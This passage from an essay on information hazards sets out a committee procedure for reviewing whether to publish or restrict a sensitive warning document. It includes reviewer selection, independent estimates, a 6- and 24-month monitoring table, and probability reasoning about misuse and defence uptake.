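### A procedure for reviewing the decision

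1. Choose the reviewers before the author has a finished draft to defend. The committee that *Epistemic Norms* proposes should also include somebody who would have to build or install the defence, since that person knows best whether the document would help. Wasil and colleagues would draw reviewers from a company's own safety, governance and security teams. These people know the work well, but may fear retaliation if they oppose a paper that their bosses want to publish.
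2. Have each reviewer fill in the estimate alone, with ranges, before discussing it, so that they don't all copy one person's error. Two questions adapted from Wasil and colleagues can help. If the release led to a catastrophe, how would it have happened? If another group had published this first, would it have changed what we build?
3. Agree on a form of release by majority vote. For any restriction, *Epistemic Norms* requires a signed record of who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether cuts or controlled access would reduce it, which form of release the committee chose, and when or under what conditions to reconsider. If any of these is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. The public log entry also lists the kinds of material the committee withheld.
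4. Record what the committee expects to happen, and which events would change its mind.

The committee should then look for the following signs.

| | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Pitches, grant applications or speeches that cite the document | New budgets or projects that cite it, and whether they work |
| Defence | Requests for the data, first repairs, draft rules | Defences in use, rules in force, projects that stopped |
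| Restriction | Leaks, rediscovery, qualified applicants still waiting | Errors that outside critics would have caught |

If the first estimate is right and twenty organisations each have a 2% chance of starting a project because of the warning, there is only a 6% chance that two or more will. Two well-documented cases would therefore suggest that the committee's estimate was too low. Finding no cases would be much weaker evidence that the warning was safe, because that would happen 67% of the time if each organisation's chance were 2%, and still 12% of the time if it were 10%.

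An estimate that a document has a 10% chance of bringing a defence forward also can't be tested with one document. If a think tank publishes thirty warnings, each with that chance, it should expect about three to bring a defence forward, and there is only a 4% chance that none will. Organisations that publish regularly should therefore pool their records, including those for documents that seemed to have no effect.

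If two organisations cite the warning as a reason to build, the committee should recalculate the estimate, publish a correction to whatever misled them and restrict the next edition. Princeton University Press quietly deleted an already public sentence from the Smyth Report, and the committee should not do the same. If somebody else publishes the withheld details, the committee should give defenders its own version at once. If somebody challenges a restriction, *Epistemic Norms* proposes that a committee with at least half new members review the case. The think tank should stop publishing an annual ranking if, after 24 months, the committee cannot name a defender who used it.
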